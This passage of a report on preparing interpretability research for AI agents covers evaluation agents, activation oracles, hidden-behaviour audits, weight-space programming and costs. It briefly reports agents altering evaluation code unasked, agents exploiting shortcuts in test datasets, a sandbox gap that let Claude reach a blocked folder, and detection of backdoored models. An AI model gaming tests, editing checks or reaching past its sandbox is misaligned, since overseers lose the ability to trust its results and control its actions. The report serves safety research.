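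A program could handle part of the coherence check by rejecting any report that cites an experiment missing from the agent's log. Checking reproducibility is also fairly easy to automate because the experiments run entirely on computers. But an agent can pass both checks and still be wrong. If it planned a test that cannot distinguish two explanations, followed the plan and reported the result accurately, a second agent would reproduce the same uninformative result.

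Generalizability comes closest to testing whether the agent understood anything. MechEvalAgent is meant to test whether reading a finding makes an agent better at predicting what will happen in a new setting. For a circuit that completes sentences about Mary and John, the new setting might have three names, or the same two names in another language. Tan considers this the most interesting dimension and the trickiest, because human reviewers also disagree about what it should mean. One reviewer may expect the method to work on other tasks, another the finding to hold in other models, and a third only the general idea to apply in similar contexts. A mechanism specific to GPT-2 could satisfy the third reviewer but not the second.

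MechEvalAgent also needs checking, and Tan says that his team does not know how to do it. A third agent could check it, but that agent would need checking too. Researchers could partly test MechEvalAgent by planting errors, much as Barez would test his system's checks by introducing side effects on purpose. For example, they could take a sound piece of research, delete the ablation from the code, leave the claim about it in the report and count how often MechEvalAgent notices. This would give it a score for detecting false claims about experiments. Planting a bad generalisation would be much harder, because the researchers would first have to agree on what a good one is.

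## Shared tools and feature libraries, and whether later AI systems will use them

Agents need software for looking inside a network, whether they are investigating it or rerunning another agent's experiments. Researchers already share much of this software for free, along with large libraries of features. Adapting it for agents is worthwhile only if agents get better results with it and later AI systems do not switch to methods that make it useless.

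### The standard operations and the packages behind them

Most interpretability experiments combine five operations.

| Operation | What the researcher does | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Record | Saves the activations at some layer while the model reads a text | What information is present there |
| Replace | Overwrites them with activations from another text | Whether a component carries the difference between the texts |
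| Remove | Sets a component's output to zero or to its average | Whether the model needs the component |
| Attribute | Splits the score of an output among the components | Which components push directly towards that output |
| Steer | Adds a direction to the activations | How the direction changes behaviour |

Attribution works because each layer only adds to the running list of activations. Leaving aside a rescaling step near the end, the model scores a possible next token by multiplying each final activation by a fixed weight for that token and adding up the products. If u is the list of weights for "Paris", then

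score("Paris") = u · h_L = u · h_0 + Σ_ℓ (u · Attn_ℓ + u · MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the input to the first layer and h_L is the output of the last. Suppose the score is 9, with 5 coming from the MLP in layer 20 and 3 from the attention in layer 18. A researcher would examine those two first. But the attention in layer 18 may also have brought in the word "France", which the MLP in layer 20 needs, so removing it could cost far more than 3 points.

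Several free packages provide these operations. TransformerLens converts many open language models into a common format and lets researchers record or overwrite the output of almost any component. nnsight works on models in their original form. Researchers write their changes inside a block of code called a context, and the changes take effect while the model runs. SAELens trains SAEs and loads published ones.

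The best-known feature libraries come from Google DeepMind. Gemma Scope, released in 2024, has more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million features for the Gemma 2 models. Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Neuronpedia indexes these and other libraries and shows the texts that activate each feature most, usually with an automatically generated label. Agents can also search the libraries, as they did in SAEScientist-Bench. But each SAE fits one place in one model, so a new model needs a new library.

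### Making the packages usable by agents

The mentoring project that published a list of automation projects in July 2025 had watched agents struggle with this software. Agents made small errors with PyTorch, the general machine-learning library that most of these packages are built on, such as using an option that existed only in some versions, but they misunderstood how interpretability packages worked as a whole. They consistently misused nnsight's context, even when they had working examples, and made the same mistakes in each new session. The participants thought agents had seen far less code for these packages than for PyTorch in training.

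Agents also changed evaluation code without being asked. An agent can do this without intending to cheat. For example, it may fix a crash caused by mismatched array sizes in a way that also changes what the evaluation measures, making the score too high or too low.

The participants proposed four remedies:

- **Single-file code.** A program converts a package into one long file, so the agent can read all of it at once. Large packages make very long files, and compressing them may remove what the agent needs.
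- **Indexed documentation.** Some coding assistants can search a package's documentation. The safety packages that the participants tried had none, or had it in a format the assistant could not index, so they suggested generating it automatically.
- **Guides based on the agent's own errors.** An agent reads the documentation, attempts typical tasks and writes down each misunderstanding with code that works. It then tries other methods and adds to the guide. Finally, a new agent receives only the guide and a task.
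- **Sandboxes.** People who know the packages build an environment with the tests already in place, and the agent may edit only certain files. For SAEs, it could change the design or the training objective but not the evaluation.

The participants wrote trial guides with Claude 3.7, an Anthropic model from early 2025, but had no benchmark to measure how much the guides helped. Agents have improved a lot since then, but in 2026 faulty code still spoiled many of the experiments that GPT-5.4 planned as part of HyVE.

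Data analysis offers some evidence that tools designed for agents work better. In *AGENTIC-IMODELS*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) had coding agents invent statistical models that predict a number from a table of data. Each statistical model had to print a description of itself, and a language model answered questions from that description alone, such as what the statistical model would predict for a given input. One existing method predicted very accurately but passed only 17% of these tests. An agent's design predicted almost as well and passed 71%, on questions the agent had not seen during development. When four data-analysis agents received a package of such models, their scores on a separate benchmark rose by between 8% and 73%.

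Those models analyse tables, and GPT-4o graded both the tests and the final analyses, so the gains may not carry over to neural networks. The experiment also gives people a reason to wait, because agents designed the improved tools themselves, using a score and data that people supplied.

### Whether internal tools help an agent

*current activation oracles are hard to use* describes the roughly one million examples used to train activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about another model's activations. In about 600,000 of the examples, the oracle has to identify words before or after a position in a text. In 300,000 it has to recover a model's background instructions, and 60,000 are ordinary questions and answers. To use an oracle, a researcher records the other model's activations, inserts them into an early layer of the oracle, and asks a question in plain English. For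 example, to find a secret word that a model was trained to hide, the researcher records the activations at the marker that opens the model's reply and asks the oracle what the word is.

The developers' forum post *Activation Oracles* reports that oracles beat every other method on two of three tests of uncovering a secret. According to Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, oracles trained on the original model also worked on versions that had received further training. However, *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that oracles often guess wrong and that their confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right.

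Later tests measured whether such tools help an agent that has to solve the whole problem. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent investigates models with hidden behaviours, using one of 13 sets of tools. The oracle tool runs the target model on 50 prompts and asks the oracle the same question five times at every token. With prompts of 20 tokens, the oracle would produce 50 × 20 × 5 = 5,000 answers, many of them probably wrong or repetitive.

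The most effective tools used a second model to write varied prompts for the target, without reading the target's internals. Tools that did read the internals helped mainly on the easier targets. Anthropic describes a "tool-to-agent gap", in which tools that gave accurate evidence when used alone often failed to improve the agent's results. Agents used the tools too little, could not separate useful evidence from noise, or formed the wrong hypothesis from the evidence. Better agents or shorter, clearer tool output might close some of this gap.

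In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested behaviour that nobody had planted. Their software finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and checks possible causes by editing the prompt and running the model again. For example, if a model adds a warning about medicines to an answer about gardening, the software could delete the user's remark about being 80 years old. If the warning then disappears, the remark was part of the cause.

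*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, the forum version of the study, describes a test of whether interpretability tools help an agent predict the results of edits. Claude Opus 4.8 received the conversation, the behaviour and one proposed edit, and estimated the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some runs it could also query the target's activations five times with one of three tools, including activation oracles. All three tools had helped in earlier tests on models with planted behaviours, but here none of them improved the predictions over reading the conversation alone.

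This is the clearest evidence so far against the idea that agents automatically benefit from internal tools. It applies to ordinary behaviour, where the text probably contains most of the clues, and to agents limited to five queries. A model that deliberately hides something leaves fewer clues in its text, so internal tools can add more.

But even the earlier gains may partly reflect weak comparisons. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues point out that a white-box tool can seem to add information that researchers could have obtained by asking the model better questions. They built 720 models that follow hidden decision rules. Some models explain their rule correctly, some give no explanation and some confidently describe a different rule. An agent sees ten of a model's decisions and predicts new ones, with or without a white-box tool. The misleading models are the important test, because asking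 them directly does not help.

Internal information has helped agents more when they could compare a model before and after further training. In one experiment, an agent given the differences in activations was compared with an agent that could only prompt the model. The first agent was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training and over 30 times better at identifying specific details.

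Agents may also do better with simple operations than with elaborate tools for reading activations. *Retrieval is Enough* describes an agent that searches a database of recorded activations and the texts that produced them. The agent can average or subtract activations or remove a direction from them, and it tests its ideas by training probes. Without a specially trained model, it discovered and detected concepts better than activation oracles and agents with SAEs.

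Oracles can also fail without warning. *when activation oracles learn not to read* reports that oracles trained on a model that hides a concept can develop a blind spot for that concept, usually while sounding confident. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) includes a useful check for whether an oracle is guessing from the words instead of reading the activations. It gives the oracle activations from the same words in different contexts. If the answers never change, the oracle is probably guessing.

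### Reading and editing weights directly

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post that raised the possibility that researchers might not need much of this software. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small networks as plain numbers and asked it to explain, repair or write networks, which they call weight-space programming. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (Kundu, 2026) lists the results of the eight experiments.

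| Task | What Astra could use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the games that four networks play | Weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shapes that three image generators draw | Weights | 3 of 3, though it took filled shapes for outlines |
| Name the training language of three text models and find the heads that copy earlier text | Weights of the middle layers, Python | Language right in 6 of 6 attempts, heads exactly right |
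| Find the more flattering of two versions of Gemma 3 270M | Weights, then also attention patterns | 0 of 4 from weights alone; 3 of 3 pairs with attention patterns |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | Weights | Success in all 1,024 trials, with 3.5% of weights changed |
| Write networks for Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix | Rules and source code | 517, 53 and 53 points; trained networks reached 25, 89 and 55 |
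| Write a network that plays Go | Python, up to 50 forward passes | Beat a trained network of the same size |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, at maths | Python, 50 forward passes | From 7.9% to 48.1% on a set of 500 problems |

Qwen often repeated itself until it reached its output length limit. Astra traced this to one direction that the MLPs in layers 15 and 19 add to the activations. In each of these layers, it changed the output weights of 64 neurons from w to w − a·u, where u is the direction and a is a number Astra chose. When one of these neurons has activation z, the edit changes the layer's output by −a·z·u. The edit is therefore steering built into the weights, and it is stronger when those neurons are more active.

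The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93% to 33%. Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20 hours, and that most of the improvement came from Qwen finishing its answers, not from new mathematical knowledge. The same approach did not help Gemma 3 270M.

### What the replications found

Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute began a replication the next day. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) reports that Astra's Breakout networks scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra also wrote networks for two mirrored versions of the game, which averaged 515, so it was not copying a known network. The trained networks that Astra beat were probably weak, since other researchers have reported 679 points with well-tuned training, though they may have scored the game differently.

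Astra seems to design a strategy as a program and then translate it into weights. Its original Breakout network used 815 of 20,486 weights. Six units in the first layer compute where the ball will land, and the second layer moves the paddle there. Two AI agents independently translated one of these networks back into Python, and both programs made the same move as the network in all 49,189 situations tested. Astra's networks averaged 50% accuracy at recognising handwritten digits, a task with no obvious program. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gave 82%, and ordinary training gave 97%.

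Astra's ability to read the networks was also more limited than the original results suggested. Each first-layer weight in the game networks belongs to a known square on the board and a known type of object, so a simple heatmap shows people much of what Astra found. When Goworek and colleagues trained networks on new games, Astra recovered the layout but missed most of the rules. For example, it identified a Whac-A-Mole game but concluded that the player collects a mole by stepping on it, when the player actually hits the mole by choosing to do nothing.

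*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) found a similar pattern with Claude Opus 5.5 and image classifiers. Claude could see from the weights that a network treated vehicles and animals differently. When Ahmed changed the order of the outputs, Claude found the two groups in their new positions but misnamed the classes, apparently because it relied on its memory of the usual order. It also mistook a classifier of satellite photos for one trained on pictures of animals.

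Kundu repeated all eight types of experiment with Claude Opus 5.5. Claude raised Qwen's maths score from 6.7% to 58.1%, but with a different method. It changed the last step of the network so that Qwen chose words more randomly, and adjusted how often Qwen wrote "Wait" or ended its reasoning. The added randomness alone accounted for about a third of the gain. *A Bias in Disguise* (2026) describes an edit that ordinary gradient training found in nine minutes on one GPU. With answers limited to 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, that edit usually reduced the loops more than Astra's did. An agent can repair a model this way, but people already had a faster method for this fault.

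Finding hidden behaviour matters more for safety than winning at Breakout. Goworek and colleagues trained two language models of 190 million parameters, one of which wrote gibberish whenever it saw a certain keyword. Astra could open the weight files but could not run code. It picked out the altered model in 10 of 10 attempts when the harmful examples were spread throughout training, and in 7 of 10 when they came only at the end. Random guessing would get at least 7 of 10 right about 17% of the time. Astra never found the keyword or described the behaviour.

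The size of language models is another obstacle. Kundu's most compact format used about 2.6 tokens per weight, or about 36,000 tokens for a network of 13,586 weights. At that rate, Qwen3.5-0.8B would take about 2 billion tokens, so an agent has to choose which weights to read or write code that summarises them. Problems can appear at much smaller sizes. In tests cited by *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), Astra without tools read networks of 353 weights reliably but did worse at 3,457. In *WeightBench*, Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi (2026) gave several models 42 tasks and concluded that the best could read small networks and write working controllers, but could not yet repair language models or distinguish an impossible edit from a hard one.

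### Which parts are likely to last

The five operations will probably remain useful if methods change, because agents used them even in the experiments that seemed to bypass the tools. Astra needed attention patterns to identify the flattering Gemma model and forward passes to repair Qwen. In a follow-up, *Exploring Weight-Space Programming* (2026), Astra also received intermediate activations. To find the heads that copy text, Astra multiplied weight matrices, a method interpretability researchers had published years earlier but nobody had mentioned to it. Fazl Barez told Hindustan Times (*AI models can tinker with one another's brains*) that these abilities probably came from training on earlier experiments by people. If so, published methods can be useful to later AI systems even when nobody maintains the software.

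Later AI systems are more likely to keep using the operations that shared packages provide than the packages themselves. A strong agent could write its own code to record activations instead of learning nnsight's conventions. Shared packages should still help when one agent checks another's work, because both can run the same tested code. They will last only if somebody keeps adding support for new models.

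Models with planted flaws and networks whose workings are known should stay useful longer than most software, since researchers can use them to test any method. Goworek and colleagues followed a 2025 recipe for poisoning models to test an ability first reported in late 2026. They suggest that AI-written networks could become new test cases, because the AI can describe each unit's purpose as it writes the network. So far, these networks look very different from trained ones: they use few weights, and some of those are enormous.

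Feature libraries are more fragile because they depend on both a model and a method. Gemma Scope became less useful for studying Google's newest models when Gemma 3 came out, and all its dictionaries would lose much of their value if researchers settled on neurons instead of SAE features. Neuronpedia's search pages could remain useful, since a list of the texts that most activate a unit is just as informative for a neuron. Recorded activations and their texts also depend on the model, but an agent can analyse them without assuming that SAE features are the right units. People preparing for later agents should therefore keep the recordings and the code that produced each library, as well as the finished features.

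An oracle is similarly tied to the model it was trained to read and its close relatives, though developers can reuse the training recipe. Guides and indexed documentation will probably become outdated fastest, because they are written for a particular package version and around the mistakes of a particular generation of agents. That matters less if agents write the guides themselves.

Sandboxes are likely to remain useful because more capable agents are better at finding ways around rules. Kundu at first blocked Claude's access only to the project's own files, then discovered that Claude could still read a folder containing the original version of a model it was supposed to analyse. Kundu closed the gap before the experiment on that model and found no sign that Claude had used it in earlier experiments. In the Turing Institute's translation of the Breakout network, only instructions limited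 what the agents could do, and the team relied on another agent to check afterwards that the agents had followed them.

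## What the preparation costs, and when to pay it

Preparing interpretability research for AI agents takes computing power, language-model calls and researchers' time. Computing is mostly cheap, except for large feature libraries and careful tests on real language models. Researchers' time is usually the larger expense.

### Labels, dictionaries and libraries

In July 2024 EleutherAI estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Meta's Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Most of the saving came from scoring labels by detection, which needs about 780 input tokens to check a label against five texts, instead of by simulation, which needs about 24,000.

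*A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens in September 2026. With EleutherAI's token counts, labeling a feature and checking the label on five texts would cost about 0.8 cents, or $11,700 for all 1.5 million features. So a leading model costs a little more for this job than in 2024, though it probably writes better labels. But EleutherAI's experiments checked each feature on 70 texts, which would raise the total to about $77,000 if the texts were sent in groups of five. Most of that would go to resending the same 725 tokens of instructions with each group, so larger groups would cost much less.

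Training one small dictionary is also affordable. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that training an SAE on a language model took about 24 hours on a single A100 GPU. That would cost about $165 even at the price of the faster H100, which *AIProver* (2026) lists as $6.88 an hour on demand from Amazon on 24 September 2026. According to *Llama Scope* (2024), one A100 is enough to train an SAE on a model with 8 billion parameters if the program generates activations during training. Saving the activations first takes about 2 terabytes of fast storage, but avoids generating them again for each new SAE.

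Researchers may be able to spend even less by training on less data. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), an SAE for Qwen3-8B trained on a tenth of the data scored 0.954 on reconstruction and 0.744 on label quality, against 0.958 and 0.763 for the full run. According to the paper's full title, similar behaviour does not guarantee the same features. An SAE trained on less data may therefore be good enough for comparing designs, but a poor basis for a library whose individual features other people will study.

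Confirming an improvement costs much more than searching for one. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, training an SAE on artificial data took 20 minutes. At that rate, one GPU could train 72 SAEs in a day for about $165 at Amazon's H100 price. Chanin estimated in early 2026 that properly testing a single change on real language models could easily cost $1,000.

Large libraries cost far more. *Gemma Scope* (2024) reports that the project used more than 20% of the computing that went into training GPT-3 and saved about 20 pebibytes of activations. Google DeepMind (2024) put the project's computing at about 15% of what it took to train Gemma 2 9B. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. An H100 running at a third of its top speed would need roughly 50,000 hours to do a fifth of that, which would cost about $350,000 at Amazon's price, before storage and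 salaries. This is only a rough guide to what Google paid. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025) reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, roughly five times as much as the first project, and more than a trillion trained parameters.

### Agents that run for days

Several teams have published what they spent on having agents do research with little or no supervision. None of the projects below is about interpretability, but they show what a similar search in that field might cost.

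*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) gives the cost of Anthropic's April 2026 experiment, in which nine copies of Claude had to find ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) had agents improve the code that trains small models. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) follows an agent through ten weeks of designing neural networks. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) compares agents that write whole papers.

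| Project | Work done | Reported use | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 800 agent-hours in five days | Computing and model calls | About $18,000, or $22 an hour |
| Ning and colleagues, first task | 1,500 trials | At most 4,000 H100-hours | At most $27,500, without model calls |
| Ning and colleagues, second task | 200 trials | At most 2,400 H100-hours | At most $16,500, without model calls |
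| *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* | Ten weeks | About 2,400 GPU-hours | About $16,500 at the H100 price, without model calls |
| *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* | 117 papers | Whole run | About $1,000, or $9 a paper |

The dollar figures for the three GPU projects use Amazon's September 2026 price. Ning and colleagues did not count the computing they used for setup and preliminary runs.

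Elaborate software around an agent can waste money. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a heavily engineered system called FARS cost about $1,040 a paper, but Claude Code with a minimal setup got a higher average review score (5.45 against 5.06). Long sessions are expensive too, because the agent reprocesses its growing record at every step. In the robotics study, input tokens outnumbered output tokens more than twentyfold. Spending more didn't reliably improve success rates either. Opus 5.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and succeeded more often (77% against 64%).

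*We should try to automate AI safety work asap* (2025) gives the most specific budget for an organisation. Hobbhahn imagines a funder giving $2.5 million to a group that automates one safety idea, with $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for computing during development and $400,000 for a final experiment. The experiment repeats the method with a budget that doubles each time, up to $200,000. If results improve predictably with spending, the funder pays for larger runs; otherwise, the group closes or tries again with a similar budget.

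Running the experiment in stages limits the loss, since all the runs up to $50,000 together cost about $100,000. Hobbhahn wants safety methods that would give a developer a predictable gain from $1 billion of computing. For interpretability, the value of the experiment would depend on how well its score measures the quality of the features. The dictionary test SCR ranked a perfect dictionary below trained ones, so if the group used it, a smooth rise with spending would not show that the features were getting better.

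### Researchers' time

In July 2025, people who had watched agents use interpretability packages suggested that someone who knows the packages could build a good sandbox in a day, which is probably the least work of any item on the list. A shared benchmark takes much more work. For example, the announcement of SAEBench by Karvonen and colleagues has 14 authors.

Wen and colleagues worked hard to make their three test datasets difficult to cheat on, but the agents still found shortcuts in two of them. In the maths set, the most frequent answer to a problem was often correct. In the coding set, an agent worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those groups tended to be right. Only the third dataset was suitable for the main search. Limiting the agents' submissions reduced the cheating only when the limit was very strict, at around ten in hundreds of hours.

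AI can write some of the test questions. *AutoSciBench* (2026) reports that questions in biology, materials science and medical imaging cost $22 to $58 each with Claude Opus 4.8 and $110 to $114 each with GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, twenty interpretability tasks would cost about $450 to $2,300. Researchers would still have to check that each answer was right and that the question tested something worth knowing.

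Maintenance can take more time than the original work. If a sandbox takes a day to build and half a day each month to keep working with new models and package versions, a year of upkeep takes six days.

Reviewing may become the largest cost. If a researcher's time costs $100 an hour and carefully reading one agent-written paper takes three hours, reading all 117 papers would take 351 hours and cost $35,100. Producing them cost $1,000. Supervising one long project is easier to fit into a working day. The ten-week architecture project needed one to two hours of passive monitoring a day while the agent was active, plus occasional interventions. The researchers don't claim that this was cheaper than having a person do the work.

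The experiment by Wen and colleagues suggests that agents can be worth the money even when they cost more than human researchers. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. At $100 an hour, that is about $11,000 of work, less than the agents cost. The best of these methods closed 23% of the gap between the weak teacher and a strong model trained on correct answers, while the agents closed 97%. But when the team tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

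### The research that people give up

A researcher who builds benchmarks has less time for questions that no benchmark covers. Wen and colleagues say that working on well-specified problems also takes time away from vaguer, riskier ideas that need human judgement. They argue that handing over the well-specified problems will free people to work on those ideas. Their experiment does not test this, because it measures the agents' results and not what researchers did with the time they saved.

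Indirect evidence suggests that researchers already favour work that can be scored. They have built many SAE designs to improve reconstruction, and Sharkey and colleagues noted that circuit researchers have favoured behaviours that are simple to define. Neither observation shows that automation worsens the neglect of work that is hard to score. Agents might do the easily scored work and leave people to do the rest, or they might produce so many scored results that people spend their time checking them.

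The people who can design a good metric are probably also the ones who could work on the field's definitions. The two jobs partly overlap, since designing a metric for feature dictionaries requires deciding what a feature is. Someone who spends a year maintaining package guides makes much less progress on definitions along the way.

### Small projects first

In the example for postponing a large project, a team finishes ten small projects in six months, then the large one in two more with better agents. The alternative is to do only the large project, which takes seven months. A fair comparison would let the team that starts with the large project use better agents too.

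The table assumes that the improved agents become available after six months, and that each team does all the projects.

| What better agents speed up | Large project first | Small projects first |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7 + 6 = 13 months | 6 + 7 = 13 months |
| Only the large project | 7 + 6 = 13 months | 6 + 2 = 8 months |
| Both, by the same factor | 7 + 1.7 = 8.7 months | 6 + 2 = 8 months |

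Doing the small projects first saves five months only if agents speed up engineering-heavy work much more than small experiments. If they speed up both equally, this order saves about three weeks but delays the large result by a month. In that case, doing the large project first is better whenever other work depends on it.

Writing the proposal early is a separate decision. A week of writing costs $4,000 at $100 an hour, and the team will use the proposal once. If there is an even chance that new results make it obsolete, it has to save two weeks of later work when it remains usable to break even. Researchers can make it less likely to become obsolete by deciding on the question and the test of success now and choosing the software when the project starts.

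### A break-even rule

Preparation pays if

N × s × p > C

where N is the number of later uses, s is the saving per use, p is the chance that the tool is still relevant when people want it, and C is its cost, including upkeep and the value of the work given up. The table applies the rule to a sandbox that takes a day and a feature library that takes five people a year. All the numbers are assumptions, except that the number of experiments matches what one GPU could train in a day on artificial data, and the library's $350,000 for computing comes from the rough estimate for Gemma Scope.

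| | One-day sandbox | Year-long feature library |
|---|---|---|
| Cost (C) | $800 | $1,350,000 |
| Later uses (N) | 72 experiments | 200 research projects |
| Saving per use (s) | $50 (half an hour) | $10,000 (100 hours) |
| Chance it is still relevant (p) | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Expected saving | $2,880 | $1,000,000 |

The sandbox pays for itself after 20 experiments, so whether it is worth the cost depends on how many experiments the project will run. An agent running in a loop passes 20 within a day, and even if each experiment saved only five minutes, the sandbox would pay for itself in two days. A project with five experiments would save $200, for a net loss of $600. Whether the sandbox will still be relevant next year hardly matters, because most of the return comes in the first week.

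The library's expected saving is $350,000 less than its cost. It would be worth building if its chance of staying relevant were 0.7, which would raise the expected saving to $1.4 million. There is some evidence for optimism, since Tan and colleagues built their 2026 benchmark on the Gemma Scope dictionaries, which had been released two years earlier. But that is one successful library, and we can learn little from it about the ones that people stopped using.

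The saving per project matters even more, because it could fall much further. If later agents could train and label whatever dictionary a project needs for $1,000 less than it costs to adapt a shared one, the library would have no advantage. If the library still saved each project $1,000, the total saving would be at most $200,000, even with no risk of obsolescence. A team can reduce this risk by publishing the library one layer at a time and stopping when demand falls, much as Hobbhahn's funder would stop after a disappointing run.

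For a metric, s can be negative. If a score favours worse dictionaries, each use adds harm, and an agent will use it thousands of times. A week spent trying to break a metric is therefore worth more than most software. The rule also leaves out the value of speed. A tool that fails the rule might still be worth building if it shortens the delay before safety researchers can use a powerful new model.

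### Speeding up the wrong research

Some people worry that preparation will speed up the development of more capable AI as well as safety research. An agent improving SAEs would propose a change, run it, read the score and try again. Ning and colleagues' agents work the same way, and in one task they raised a small language model's test score by 38.7% with a fixed training budget. Tan and colleagues present their interpretability benchmark as a contribution to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. One person who was raising money to automate safety research at first kept the proposal private because others might use it to make AI more capable.

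Advocates of preparation reply that their tools help safety research more than capabilities research, because agents already know the popular packages that capabilities researchers use. A guide to nnsight, for example, helps agents use an interpretability package they know less well. Hobbhahn adds that companies should use each new system for safety work first and give early access to teams working on defence.

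The reply is convincing for package guides but weaker for general systems that run agents in a loop. Companies already build such systems for their own research, so a public version from a safety group may add little, though smaller developers could benefit. Hobbhahn's rule about early access depends on the companies that own the models, and an outside organisation cannot enforce it.

Successful interpretability research could also improve capabilities directly, whoever builds the tools. GPT-6 Astra's repair of Qwen is only weak evidence of a special danger, because ordinary training fixed the same fault quickly. The concern would be more serious if agents started using interpretability to find improvements that ordinary training could not match.
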